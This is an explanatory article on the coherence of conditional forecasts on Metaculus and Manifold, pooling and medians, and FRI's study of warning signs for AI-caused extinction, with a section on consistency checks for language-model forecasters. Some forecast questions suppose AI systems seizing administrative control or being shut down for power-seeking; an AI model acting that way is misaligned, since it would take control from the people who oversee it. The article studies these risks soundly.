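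The 17% implied for Bing is imprecise. If all three inputs are rounded to whole percentages, it could be anywhere from 8% to 25%, because the branches are only 12 points apart and a one-point error in the child forecast moves the answer by about eight points. It is safer to calculate P(A) from the other three numbers and compare it with the published child forecast.

There is also a limit on how high a branch can go. A and B together can't be more likely than A alone, so P(A|B) × P(B) is at most P(A), and

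P(A|B) ≤ P(A) / P(B).

P(A|B) also has a lower limit when P(A) and P(B) add up to more than 100%, because the two events then have to overlap. If B has a 70% chance and A has a 40% chance, the chance of both is at least 10%, so P(A|B) is between 14% and 57%. De Finetti proved more generally that the probabilities a person has already given set bounds on any further one. According to *Reassessing Accuracy Rates of Median Decisions* (2017), he named this the fundamental theorem of probability only in his last book.

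The upper limit matters most for rare outcomes. If someone gives human extinction from AI a 0.1% chance and some warning sign a 20% chance, seeing the warning sign can raise their estimate to 0.5% at most. A forecaster who thinks a warning sign is likely and would indicate far greater danger should already include much of that danger in their estimate. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used this limit to check answers during the survey for *Conditional Trees*, FRI's report on finding informative questions about AI risk.

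If someone also posts the pair in reverse, *Bayes' theorem* provides another check:

P(B|A) = P(A|B) × P(B) / P(A).

With the numbers above, the chance that Bing reached 5%, given that Alphabet fell, should be 56% × 17% / 46%, or about 20%.

De Finetti's betting test also works on conditional pairs. Suppose a person treats 56%, 44% and 40% as fair prices. They buy a called-off ticket on each branch, for 56 and 44 cents, and sell an ordinary ticket on Alphabet's fall for 40 cents. If Bing reaches 5%, they get the 44 cents back and lose 16 cents overall. If Bing falls short, they get the 56 cents back and lose 4 cents. Alphabet's fall doesn't change either loss, because the payout on the remaining called-off ticket covers what they owe on the ordinary one. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) gives the general theorem that a set of probabilities is coherent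 exactly when nobody can construct a set of bets against it that guarantees a loss.

Called-off bets leave a loophole. Someone who gives B no chance could forecast both A and "not A" at 70% if B happens, and expect to lose no money because every bet would be cancelled. *Conditional Random Quantities and Compounds of Conditionals* (2013) closes the loophole with a definition of coherence that tests every subset of a person's conditional probabilities separately. The two 70% forecasts fail when tested together, however unlikely B is.

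### Coherent people, incoherent averages

A crowd can fail these checks even if everyone in it passes them. In this invented example, each forecaster's P(A) follows from the other three numbers, and the last row averages each column.

| | P(B) | P(A\|B) | P(A\|not B) | P(A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster 1 | 90% | 90% | 10% | 82% |
| Forecaster 2 | 10% | 30% | 10% | 12% |
| Average | 50% | 60% | 10% | 47% |

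The averages for the parent and the branches imply that P(A) is 50% × 60% + 50% × 10%, or 35%. The forecasters' own answers for P(A) average 47%.

The 12 points are missing because Forecaster 1 thinks both that B is likely and that it matters a lot. In general, the gap is the covariance, across forecasters, between P(B) and the difference between the two branches. Here the forecasters are either side of the average by 40 points on P(B) and 30 points on the difference, so the covariance is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. The gap disappears if the people who think B is likely expect it to matter as much as everyone else does.

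Weighting each person's "if yes" forecast by their P(B) also removes it. The pooled branch is then

(0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.84,

and 50% × 84% + 50% × 10% is 47%. (The "if no" branch needs weights of P(not B), which make no difference here because both forecasters say 10%.) This is the same as averaging the forecasters' chances that A and B both happen, which are 81% and 3%, and dividing the result by the average P(B). It works because averaging keeps unconditional probabilities coherent. As Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, shows, if each person's probabilities for a set of mutually exclusive outcomes add up to 100%, their averages do too.

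The crowd's P(A|B) could be 60% or 84%, depending on how the two forecasters are weighted. If B happened and both stuck to what they had said, their average forecast of A would be 60%. The 84% gives Forecaster 1 nine times as much weight as Forecaster 2. By Bayes' theorem, this is the right weighting for a reader who initially thought that one of the two was right but had no idea which. Forecaster 1 gave B nine times the probability that Forecaster 2 did, so B happening would be evidence in Forecaster 1's favour. A reader who thinks that one correct call shows little about who understands the subject would stay nearer to 60%.

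Another way of averaging, *geometric pooling*, removes this inconsistency but introduces a different one. It multiplies people's probabilities for each outcome, takes a root and rescales the results to add up to 100%. For the two forecasters, P(A|B) is 66% whether their forecasts are pooled before or after learning that B happened. But P(A) is 35% if we pool their probabilities for the four combinations of A and B, and 44% if we pool their probabilities for A directly.

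*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) cites a proof that no formula can avoid both kinds of inconsistency, and a reply from the statisticians Lindley, Genest and Zidek, who argued that a pooled forecast is nobody's belief and needn't meet the same requirements as one. Their argument is a fair defence of the people in the crowd, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to use the pooled numbers in a calculation, since 35% and 47% could lead to different decisions.

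The discrepancy can be much larger. Suppose one person gives Bing a 90% chance of succeeding, and gives Alphabet's fall an 80% chance if Bing succeeds and 20% if it doesn't. Another gives Bing a 10% chance, and gives Alphabet's fall a 20% chance if Bing succeeds and 80% if it doesn't, reasoning that if Bing fails it will be because some other company's chatbot has replaced search engines altogether. Each person's forecasts are consistent, and both put Alphabet's fall at 74% overall. But when their forecasts are averaged, each branch is 50% while the child forecast is still 74%, 24 points above either branch.

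FRI's report seems to contain a small real example of an incoherent crowd forecast. McCaslin and colleagues asked seven *superforecasters*, generalists with strong records on short-term questions, for the probability of each of 16 combinations of four warning signs, and for the probability of extinction from AI under each combination. They made sure that each person's probabilities for the combinations added up to 100%, then averaged the two kinds of answer separately. Together, the averages imply a 0.94% chance of extinction. In an earlier survey, the full group of eight had averaged 0.25%. Since then, one of the seven had raised their estimate from 0.1% to 0.4% and another from 1% to 4.2%, while the other five had not changed theirs, so the seven people's own estimates average at most about 0.8%. The separate averages would imply a higher figure than this if those who thought the warning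 signs more likely tended to find them less alarming.

### What medians do

Metaculus publishes medians, which need not add up to 100% even when each forecaster's probabilities do. If three forecasters each give a different candidate an 80% chance of winning a three-way election and the other two candidates 10% each, the median for every candidate is 10%, and the three medians add up to 30%. Metaculus' FAQ says that the medians in a question group "are not constrained to sum to 100%", and it describes a conditional pair as a special kind of question group.

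Medians can also break the law of total probability. Take the two people who disagree about what Bing's failure would mean, and add a third who answers 50% to everything. The median is 50% for the parent and for both branches, which implies 50% for the child, but the child's median is 74%. Weighting the branches by each person's P(B) no longer reliably fixes this, because that method relies on the mean of a sum equalling the sum of the means, and medians don't generally have this property.

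Medians preserve order. If every forecaster thinks an event is at least as likely by 2030 as by 2027, the median for 2030 will be at least as high as the median for 2027, as long as the same people answer both questions and have the same weight on each. But a sum ties the branches of a conditional pair to the ordinary questions, and preserving order doesn't guarantee that the medians satisfy that sum.

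To find out whether any forecaster was incoherent, someone would have to look at the answers of individuals who had forecast all four numbers.

### Different people, dates and wording

On a real platform, many people haven't forecast all four, and most of the Bing question's forecasters never answered the one about Alphabet. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* gives an example where each judge is coherent but answers only some of the questions, and the averages are incoherent. This could easily happen with the Bing pair. Investors might answer only the question about Alphabet and put the chance of its fall at 30%, while people who follow search engines answer only the pair and say 56% and 44%. The two groups would then disagree about Alphabet without anyone contradicting themselves.

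The same caution applies to adding up forecasts from separate questions. In the comments on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader compared Metaculus' forecast for a 10% fall in population from any cause with the total of the forecasts for particular causes, a 14% probability. The overall forecast was higher, as it should be if there are other possible causes, but the reader pointed out that different people had forecast each question.

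Forecasts also go out of date at different speeds. If Microsoft announced a deal that made Bing the default search engine on a popular phone, the forecast for Bing might rise within hours, while the forecast for Alphabet stayed the same until people revisited it. When someone renews a forecast in a Metaculus question group, all of their forecasts in the group are renewed, which should keep the two branches of a pair equally up to date. The parent and the child have their own pages, so people have to renew those forecasts separately.

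A median can move even when nobody has changed their mind. In an example from Metaculus' FAQ, Alex forecasts 80% and Bailey 60%, so the community forecast is 70%. It drops to 60% when Cedar joins at 20%, then to 50% when Bailey withdraws. If Bailey's forecasts on related questions still stood, the withdrawal alone could make the published forecasts inconsistent with one another.

Wording causes trouble when a reader compares questions that are only roughly the same, such as a Metaculus pair and a Manifold market that use different sources for Bing's market share. A Metaculus pair takes its wording from its own parent and child, which avoids this, but the parent might be annulled. The law of total probability then needs a third term. Suppose Bing has a 20% chance of reaching 5%, a 70% chance of falling short, and a 10% chance of being merged into another product so that nobody can measure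 its share. If Alphabet would have only a 10% chance of falling in that last case, the forecast for Alphabet's fall should be

20% × 56% + 70% × 44% + 10% × 10% = 43%,

which is below both branches and perfectly coherent.

Very small probabilities cause a different problem because a website may not accept them. Suppose the lowest forecast a site allows is 0.1%, and a person thinks a catastrophe has a 0.1% chance if B happens and almost none if it doesn't. If they give B a 10% chance, the catastrophe is about 0.01% likely overall. They have to enter 0.1% for the child and for both branches, so B appears to make no difference, even though they believe it would raise the risk tenfold above its overall level. If they instead gave B a 1% chance and the catastrophe a 1% chance if B happened, they would enter 1% for the "if yes" branch and 0.1% for the other branch and the child, which is coherent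 only if B is impossible.

Even where a site accepts tiny probabilities, forecasters have little reason to be exact about them. Metaculus' scores FAQ notes that moving from 99% to 99.9% raises a forecaster's score by only 0.009 if they are right and lowers it by 2.3 if they are wrong. The same figures apply to moving from 1% to 0.1% on an unlikely event. Someone who believes the probability is 0.1% gains only about 0.007 on average by entering it instead of 1%, though the two forecasts differ by a factor of ten.

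### What would enforce coherence

Metaculus has no mechanism that keeps forecasts on separate questions consistent with each other. A forecaster who notices that the community's forecasts are incoherent can try to earn points by entering better ones, but a single forecast hardly moves the median of a large crowd.

Traders in a market can move prices and have a reason to. If Manifold had separate markets at 56%, 44% and 40%, a trader could exploit the inconsistency from the earlier example by buying a Yes share on Alphabet's fall for M0.40 and a No share in each conditional market, for M0.44 and M0.56. The trader would make M0.16 if Bing reached 5% and M0.04 if it didn't. But the three shares cost M1.40, and if Bing has a 10% chance of reaching 5%, the average return is only 3.7%. A trader who could earn 5% elsewhere would leave the prices alone, even though the profit is certain.

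A single market on all four combinations of A and B, like the one BoltonBailey proposed, makes coherence much easier to achieve. If the four shares together cost M0.95, anyone can buy the set, collect M1 and keep M0.05. Once the prices add up to M1, P(A), P(B) and both branches are consistent because they are all calculated from the same four prices. Small price errors still become large errors in P(A|B) when B is unlikely.

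Metaculus could do something similar with its *multiple choice* questions, where each forecaster divides 100% among the options. The options for the Bing pair would be both events, Bing's success alone, Alphabet's fall alone, and neither. When Metaculus introduced the format, it included a button that distributes any leftover probability in proportion to what the forecaster has already entered. Pettigrew compares this kind of repair with adding the same amount to every option. If someone gives an event a 50% chance and its opposite 10%, the proportional repair gives 83% and 17%, while equal additions give 70% and 30%. Both results are coherent, so choosing between them requires another criterion.

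### Why coherence does not show accuracy

Incoherence reduces accuracy. Predd and colleagues proved in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) that for any incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set gets a better total score whatever happens. For example, the person who gave Bing a 30% chance of reaching 5% and an 80% chance of falling short would get a total logarithmic score of −2.813 if Bing succeeds and −0.580 if it fails. Forecasts of 25% and 75% would score −2.773 and −0.575, which is better in both cases.

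Hess and Levine use this to measure how incoherent a set of forecasts is. They find the nearest coherent set, with distance defined by the scoring rule, and the original forecasts must score worse than that set by at least the distance between them. In the Bing example, the original forecasts add up to 110%, but the penalty is small. The nearest coherent forecasts, 24.7% and 75.3%, score only about 0.013 nats better whichever outcome occurs. A coherent forecaster who gave Bing a 90% chance of reaching 5% would have scored about 2.0 nats worse on that question alone than one who said 25%.

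The other half of Predd and colleagues' theorem is that no forecast beats a coherent one in every possible outcome. Two different coherent forecasts therefore either each do better in some outcome or score the same in all of them, so coherence can't settle which is right. Someone could repair the incoherent 56%, 44% and 40% by raising the child to 46%, or by lowering the "if no" branch to 38%. The two repairs would imply different effects for Bing, and only events could show which forecast was better.

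Coherence may still be a clue to which people are accurate. *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, by Collins, Mandel and colleagues, describes earlier research in which giving more weight to more coherent forecasters made the pooled forecast more accurate. That makes sense if carelessness causes both incoherence and inaccuracy. But a forecaster can answer a conditional pair coherently without thinking about how the two events are related. Someone who puts Alphabet's fall at 40% and copies 40% into both branches will pass every test in this section, whatever probability they give for Bing.

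## What platform records show about coherence and accuracy

Metaculus and Manifold have both run conditional questions for years, and some have resolved, but nobody appears to have published an audit of the results. There are therefore no published figures on how well calibrated the forecasts are on either site, how many forecasters a question typically attracts, or how many branches Metaculus has annulled.

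### What the general track records leave out

A site is well *calibrated* if its forecasts match how often events happen, so that about 70% of the events it puts at 70% happen. Manifold checks its own calibration on a sample of about 91,000 trades from resolved yes-or-no markets with at least 15 traders. Its *Brier score*, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, is 0.173. Perfect forecasts would score 0, and forecasting 50% every time would score 0.25.

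A wider collection in *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* includes resolved markets that had at least three traders and ran for at least a week. It excludes N/A resolutions, which removes conditional markets whose condition failed, and it mixes the remaining conditional markets with ordinary ones. *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* reviews resolved yes-or-no and numerical questions about AI and finds that forecasters did better on the numerical ones.

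A pooled calibration record can look excellent even when the conditional questions in it are poorly calibrated. Suppose 5% of the markets priced at 70% are conditional, and only half of those resolve YES, while exactly 70% of the others do. Overall, 69% of the markets priced at 70% then resolve YES.

The Conditional Cup would be a good place to start an audit. If 20 of its scored branches had forecasts near 70%, luck alone would typically move the share that came true by ten points in either direction, so only large errors would be detectable. Forecasts that depend on unlikely conditions would be even harder to check. If every parent question had a 10% chance of resolving yes, only about six of the roughly 60 planned "if yes" branches would be scored.

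### FRI's questions on AI risk

In August 2024 FRI brought the main questions from its AI-risk study to Metaculus to compare the site's users with the people in the study. The series, which McCaslin and colleagues drew from the study, centers on an *ultimate question*, whether AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. It also has four *indicator questions* about nearer events that the study found informative about that outcome, and four conditional pairs, each linking one indicator to the ultimate question.

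Two of the four Metaculus indicators have deadlines in 2030. *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* is, roughly, about people losing control of an administration to AI. *Between 2023 and 2030, will revenue from deep learning double* (2024) is about whether revenue from the technology behind current AI will double every two years. The other two run to 2050. *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down* is about a shutdown prompted by an AI system's power-seeking behaviour, and *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people* (2024) is about whether the policy response to such a catastrophe would be insufficient.

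The user lbiii (2024) posted Metaculus' version of the ultimate question, *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*. It had 44 forecasters in January 2025 and 76 by late October.

| Question | Community forecast | Forecasters | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population below 5,000 by 2100 | 1% | 44 | 22 January 2025 |
| Population below 5,000 by 2100 | 2% | 76 | 29 October 2025 |
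| Administrative disempowerment by 2030 | 7.9% | 16 | 22 January 2025 |
| Deep-learning revenue doubles every two years | 40% | 29 | 13 September 2025 |
| Shutdown for power-seeking by 2050 | 70% | 12 | 8 October 2024 |
| Insufficient response, if AI kills over a million | 69% | 22 | 22 February 2025 |

These crowds are small, and their forecasts can change quickly. The revenue forecast shifted by 21 points in the week before 13 September, so combining figures from different months is risky.

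Forecasters also disagreed widely in January, when the median was 1% but the mean was 19.1%. At least half of them must have said 1% or less, so if all forecasts were weighted equally, the rest must have averaged at least 37%.

Branch forecasts for the four Metaculus pairs are not readily available, so the total-probability test can't be run on them. The ordinary forecasts still limit which branch values would be coherent. On a day when the median forecasts were 1% for extinction and 7.9% for disempowerment, the "if yes" branch, extinction given disempowerment, could be no higher than 12.7%. Using the mean extinction forecast of 19.1% instead of the median removes that limit. A published branch of 30% would therefore be incoherent with the median but not with the mean.

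### The same pairs on Manifold

Manifold has prices for a version of the pairs. Its market *Conditional on the following events* has all eight branches, and three of the indicators have their own markets: *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* (five traders), *Between 2023 and 2030, will revenue from deep learning double* (three traders) and *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down* (eight traders). The last column of the table gives the P(U) that each set of prices implies, where U is the ultimate question and c is the indicator.

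| Indicator | P(c) | P(U\|c) | P(U\|not c) | Implied P(U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative disempowerment | 34% | 34% | 8% | 16.8% |
| Revenue doubling | 25% | 13% | 5% | 7.0% |
| Shutdown for power-seeking | 66% | 45% | 13% | 34.1% |

All three rows are about the same event, so the last column should have the same number in each row, but the highest is nearly five times the lowest. The branches are inconsistent even without the prices for the indicators. The revenue pair implies that P(U) is between 5% and 13%, and the shutdown pair implies that it is between 13% and 45%. Rounding aside, only 13% satisfies both, and that would mean revenue was certain to double and no AI system would ever be shut down for seeking power.

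These prices are clearly incoherent, but only two people had traded in the market that contains the eight branches, and the prices may come from different days. They show how little pressure there is to keep a neglected set of markets consistent, and almost nothing about what a large crowd would predict. Manifold has found that its calibration stops improving between 10 and 20 traders, and none of these markets had that many.

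The fourth pair can't be tested in this way even in principle, because both branches assume a catastrophe before 2050. They stand at 66% if the response is insufficient and 4% if it is not. To calculate P(U), a reader would also need the chance of a catastrophe and the chance of extinction by 2100 if none happens by 2050.

Larger crowds on Metaculus have also produced forecasts that appear to contradict each other. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* compares a 0.3% forecast of human extinction by 2100 with Metaculus' Ragnarök series, a group of questions about global catastrophes and their causes. The series implied a 12.16% chance that the population would fall by more than 95%, or 3.66% in a version that gave more weight to forecasters with good records.

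Extinction is a much stronger claim than a 95% fall, so the two forecasts can be consistent, but only if such a fall would lead to extinction at most 2.5% of the time, or 8.2% with the lower figure. Metaculus has a conditional question on almost exactly this, which it listed alongside lbiii's in October 2025. Its 44 forecasters gave a 22% chance of extinction within 20 years of the population falling below 400 million. Multiplying 22% by 12.16% gives 2.7%, nine times the direct forecast. At another time, though, the direct forecast was 0.5% and the chance of the population fall was 3.5%, which gives 0.8% when multiplied by 22%. The gap between 0.5% and 0.8% is small enough that different forecasters, different dates and the extra 20 years could explain it.

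### Scores that arrive in 2100

The ultimate question does not resolve until July 2100. Under Metaculus' default withdrawal rule, a forecast made in August 2024 can stand until early 2032 even if the forecaster never looks at it again. In each conditional pair, one branch is annulled when the indicator resolves in 2030 or 2050, and the other remains unresolved until 2100.

Extinction also breaks the scoring rule. For an honest probability p and an entry x, the expected log score is normally

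p ln x + (1 − p) ln(1 − x).

A forecaster who expects nobody to be left to award points after an extinction has no reason to care about the first term. The second term improves as x falls towards zero, so the forecaster's best entry is the lowest the site allows, whatever they believe. If the world survives, a forecaster who honestly said 10% scores −0.105 and one who said 0.1% scores −0.001. The same reasoning applies to each branch of a pair. If everyone followed it, both branches would be at the minimum and every indicator would look irrelevant.

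A commenter on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* made this point half-jokingly, and another replied that some forecasters probably take it seriously. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* notes that traders face the same problem, because a bet on extinction can never pay anyone.

Many people evidently ignore the incentive, since the upper half of the January forecasters averaged 37% and Manifold's traders priced several branches above 30%. One experienced Metaculus user argues that scores matter so little on questions this distant that people simply say what they think. That may be true of most of them, but a forecast of 0.1% looks the same whether the forecaster believes it or is just trying to score points, so we can't tell from the records how much of the low median reflects sincere belief.

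### The 2024 running-mate markets

Conditional markets can have weaknesses other than a distant date. In the summer of 2024, while Kamala Harris was choosing a running mate, a Manifold user created a market on whether she would win the presidency with each possible choice. Each name had its own price, and Manifold would cancel the bets on those she did not choose. The columnist Matt Yglesias cited the prices when he argued that Harris should court Republicans who disliked Donald Trump, though he said to take the prices "seriously but not literally". Manifold's politics newsletter used them to present Michigan governor Gretchen Whitmer as a strong option.

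Whitmer's price depended heavily on one trader. After someone pushed it down to 38%, this trader spent 140 mana (14 to 20 cents) to bring it back to 44%, Harris's overall chance of winning at the time. When the newsletter came out, selling those shares would have pushed the price back below 40%. The trader expected to lose only about 3 mana in fees when Harris picked someone else.

Correcting the price was cheap but unprofitable. Raising it from 38% to 44% cost about 140 mana, which bought roughly 340 shares at an average of 0.41 mana each. If 44% was the right price, a trader would earn about 10 mana on average if Harris chose Whitmer, and nothing otherwise. Whitmer would have needed nearly a 30% chance of being chosen for the trade to cover its fees on average.

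The trader concluded that people should almost never take conditional markets seriously, and should cite only the most heavily traded markets of any kind. Nate Silver, who builds election forecasts, argued that choosing Josh Shapiro over Tim Walz could not plausibly change Harris's chances by 13 points. This is further evidence of mispricing but not proof, because conditional prices can differ by more than the effect of the choice itself. The market's creator, who had also spent mana correcting strange prices, thought the prices were mostly sensible.

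One reader replied that the critic had generalized from an extreme case, since nearly all the names on the list were very unlikely to be chosen. In a market on border crossings under a Republican president, the condition has about a 50% chance if the election is close, so traders still have a good reason to correct the price. The reader accepted that this might leave a couple of points of noise, which matters little if the two branches are far apart. The newsletter's writer apologized for relying on Whitmer's price, but thought conditional markets could be useful when the condition had more than about a 25% chance.

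The reply is right about the incentive. In the earlier locked-stake calculation, which assumed a 5% return available elsewhere, prices were not worth correcting within a nine-point range for a condition with even odds, or within an 83-point range for a condition with a 1% chance. Real money may not help much for unlikely conditions either. Another commenter recalled that in 2016, on the large betting exchange Betfair, candidates with less than about a 10% chance of nomination had implied chances of winning if nominated that were scattered from 0% to 100%. This is only one person's recollection, but it is consistent with the calculation.

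This evidence shows that markets with even-odds conditions avoid one cause of error, but not that they are accurate. The running-mate market can't be used to judge their accuracy. Harris chose Walz and lost, so Manifold cancelled the other options and only the price for Walz could be compared with the election result.

### Language models on conditional questions

When a human crowd's forecasts are incoherent, it is hard to tell whether individuals are incoherent or different people answered different questions. Researchers can avoid this problem by putting every question to the same language model. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues took 242 questions from Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 written from news articles. They used a model to combine these into sets of logically related questions, such as "B", "A if B" and "A and B", then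 asked the forecasting model each question separately.

They ran ten kinds of check, three of which involve conditional probabilities. They measured inconsistency by the profit someone could guarantee by betting against a model's answers. A model failed a check if its answers were at least as inconsistent as giving an event 50% and its opposite 60%. The table gives the failure rates for o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024. It also gives the correlation between inconsistency on each check and the Brier score on ordinary questions, across models that forecast at least as well as random guessing. A positive correlation means that less consistent models tended to be less accurate.

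| Check | Failures, platform questions | Failures, news questions | Correlation, platform | Correlation, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(B) × P(A\|B) = P(A and B) | 41% | 66% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule for three events | 30% | 54% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Law of total probability | 47% | 45% | 0.20 | −0.11 |

More recent work suggests that the problem persists. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked models for the probabilities of events constructed from stock returns, then calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee by betting at those probabilities. They found substantial incoherence, which grew as the logical connections between events became richer. Adding irrelevant details to the question could make it ten times worse. They tested coherence in general, not conditional pairs in particular.

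*Latent Coherence* (2026) is closer to the pair. It compares a model's direct answer with the average of its answers under different explanations of the evidence, weighted by the probability the model gives each explanation. By the law of total probability, the two should match. A proposal by the research organisation LawZero motivated the paper. It describes an AI that would only make predictions and whose training would penalize this kind of mismatch. *Latent Coherence* tests models that have had no such training.

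The high correlations in the first row of the table may not justify using consistency as a stand-in for accuracy on questions that won't resolve for decades. The law of total probability, the check that applies directly to a conditional pair, had almost no relationship with accuracy on this measure. On a second measure, its correlation with accuracy was 0.77 for the platform questions but only 0.06 for the news questions. One possible reason is that a model can easily pass this check without knowing anything. A model that gives 50% for every question satisfies the law of total probability but fails the first check, because half of 50% is 25%, not 50%.

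Paleka and colleagues also warn that they tested a limited range of models and that better models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate. They scored accuracy on the ordinary questions, so even the 0.92 doesn't show that any model's conditional forecasts were right.

The researchers then tried to improve GPT-4o mini by making it more coherent. A program generated related questions, collected the model's answers and replaced them with the nearest consistent set, as defined by the betting measure. The model became more consistent on the checks it was corrected for, though it improved least on the law of total probability. Neither its consistency on other checks nor the accuracy of its forecasts reliably improved.

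## What the AI-risk conditional trees study found

A *conditional tree* shows how the answers to a few questions about nearer events would change the forecast of a distant one. To find questions for a tree about AI risk, FRI held interviews and turned the ideas into 75 questions about events that might signal a higher or lower chance of human extinction. In July 2023, eight superforecasters, who on average put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.25%, rated a selection of these questions. Eleven AI experts, who averaged 16.8%, each rated a few of them. McCaslin and colleagues wanted to know which events would change each group's mind. To learn whether their questions were more informative than those already on forecasting sites, they also had the superforecasters rate ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold.

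### Interview questions against popular ones

The study's main measure is *percent of maximum value of information* (POM VOI), the share of a person's uncertainty about extinction that they expect a question's answer to remove. Scores range from 0%, for a question whose answer would not change the person's forecast, to 100%, for one whose answer would tell them whether extinction will happen. The table gives the superforecasters' average scores for some of the best and worst questions.

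| Question | Source | Average POM VOI |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the response is inadequate, by 2050 | Interviews | 6.34% |
| Administrative disempowerment by AI, by 2030 | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Deep-learning revenue doubles every two years to 2030 | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Developers shut down a power-seeking AI, by 2050 | Interviews | 1.59% |
| OpenAI says it has solved the alignment of superintelligence, by mid-2027 | Platforms | 0.28% |
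| AI passes the Turing test in a public bet, by 2030 | Platforms | 0.27% |
| AI does much of companies' purchasing, by 2030 | Interviews | 0.02% |
| AI makes a full-length film from a written prompt, by 2028 | Platforms | 0.00% |
| A language model beats a top chess grandmaster, by 2028 | Platforms | 0.00% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten platform questions. Among questions with deadlines up to 2030, the interview questions were nine times as informative on average, with a p-value of .025, meaning that a gap this large would occur about one time in 40 if the two kinds were equally informative. Among questions with later deadlines, they were eleven times as informative, but the p-value was .10, so chance is a more plausible explanation for that gap.

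None of these scores is high. Even the top question would leave about 94% of a superforecaster's uncertainty in place, on average.

A question scores well only if its answer is uncertain and would change the forecast. The superforecasters gave AI a 43% chance of passing the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a computer from a person by conversation, but a pass would have raised their estimates of extinction by only about a tenth. They gave a 6% chance that AI would kill over a million people and the world would respond inadequately. That outcome would have multiplied their extinction estimates by 23 on average.

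McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that the gap is unsurprising. People tend to forecast platform questions because the events matter in themselves, and nobody on the platforms was trying to maximize this score. The interviewees were trying to, because FRI offered $1,000 to anyone whose idea led to one of the most valuable questions. McCaslin and colleagues argue that the result is still useful to planners, who could get better warning signs by paying for a deliberate search.

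The comparison also covers only the superforecasters. The experts rated just two of the ten platform questions. One of these, on whether a machine would outscore graduate students in a two-hour exam before 2040, averaged 4.2% with the experts, higher than nine of the 11 interview questions they rated. Only four experts answered it, so this is weak evidence, but the large advantage of the interview questions may be limited to people who doubt that highly capable AI would lead to extinction.

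The interviews turned up subjects that platform users had neglected. Harms from AI accounted for 20% of the topic labels FRI gave to its own questions, but only 7% of those it gave to a larger set of 265 platform questions. *Alignment*, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, accounted for 20% and 12% respectively. A member of the team also compared 31 of the interviewees' ideas about alignment with the platform questions. She judged that existing questions wholly or mostly captured only two of the ideas, and that five had no counterpart. One person who worked on the study made all these judgements, so they are only a rough guide.

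### What would change each group's mind

Thirteen questions went to both groups. The superforecasters and the experts ranked four of them very differently.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| No aligned AGI exists by 2070 | 0.37% (7th) | 14.71% (1st) |
| AI outscores graduate students before 2040 | 0.14% (12th) | 4.19% (3rd) |
| AI does much of companies' purchasing by 2030 | 0.02% (13th) | 0.98% (7th) |
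| A panel judges extinction-level pathogens feasible by 2030 | 1.37% (4th) | 0.18% (12th) |

*AGI* is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad abilities at about a human level. The AGI question resolves Yes if nobody has built AGI, or if the only AGI systems are ones that safety researchers don't trust. If it resolved Yes, the experts would raise their estimates of extinction risk by half on average, while the superforecasters would lower theirs by a fifth, which would move the groups further apart. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took "no aligned AGI" to mean there would probably be no AGI at all.

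The pathogen question resolves Yes if enough experts in virology and synthetic biology think that within the next 70 years someone could, for under $5 million, design a pathogen capable of threatening human extinction. If it resolved Yes, the superforecasters would nearly double their estimates of the probability of extinction from AI, and the experts in the study would lower theirs by about a fifth.

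Three questions scored in the top half for both the experts and the superforecasters: administrative disempowerment, the shutdown of a power-seeking AI, and heavy spending on AI combined with poor prospects for safety. McCaslin and colleagues conclude from the overall pattern that both groups care about concrete harms but mainly the experts care about alignment. They add that governments may be paying too much attention to AI's growing capabilities and investment in AI. The ratings give only mixed support for that, since the experts ranked an exam of capabilities third and the superforecasters ranked revenue growth second of the 13.

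The study also cannot show why superforecasters and AI experts rated the questions differently. Every superforecaster in it thought extinction unlikely, and every expert was more worried. FRI surveyed no sceptical experts or worried superforecasters, so the difference could come from the groups' backgrounds or from their views on extinction risk.

The experts found events after 2030 much more informative than earlier ones. Their later questions averaged 5.9%, compared with 0.63% for their 2030 questions (p = .043), and the difference held up when FRI removed any single question or respondent. If this is right, the argument won't be settled soon, because most of what would change the experts' minds lies decades away. The superforecasters' averages hardly differed, at 1.2% for the 2030 interview questions and 1.5% for the later ones.

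When the Forecasting Research Institute summarized the study on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader, Will Aldred, questioned another of the experts' answers. The experts seemed to think extinction was more than twice as likely if AI disempowered people by 2030 than if it didn't. Aldred agreed that such an event would be a sign of a more dangerous world, but he thought it might also frighten governments and companies into acting. It was not at all obvious to him which effect would be larger.

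FRI replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, so nobody should read much into a single figure. It added that the experts might expect people to respond less strongly to lost voting rights or frozen bank accounts than to deaths. In a separate FRI project, a group that included many of the same experts expected to be less worried if AI killed many people or caused great damage, mostly for the reason Aldred gave.

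The superforecasters' top-scoring question avoids this ambiguity by including the response in the condition. It resolves Yes only if a panel decides, within two years of the deaths, that the world has cut the chance of another such disaster by less than 10%. This makes a Yes easier to interpret but less likely.

### Four warnings together

The effects of individual warning signs can't simply be multiplied together. In FRI's follow-up survey, multiplying the average factors by which each of the four signs would raise the risk gives about 1,400, which would take the superforecasters' probability of extinction from 0.25% to about 350%. The signs overlap, since other bad signs are likely if AI has already killed a million people, and a few extreme answers inflate the averages.

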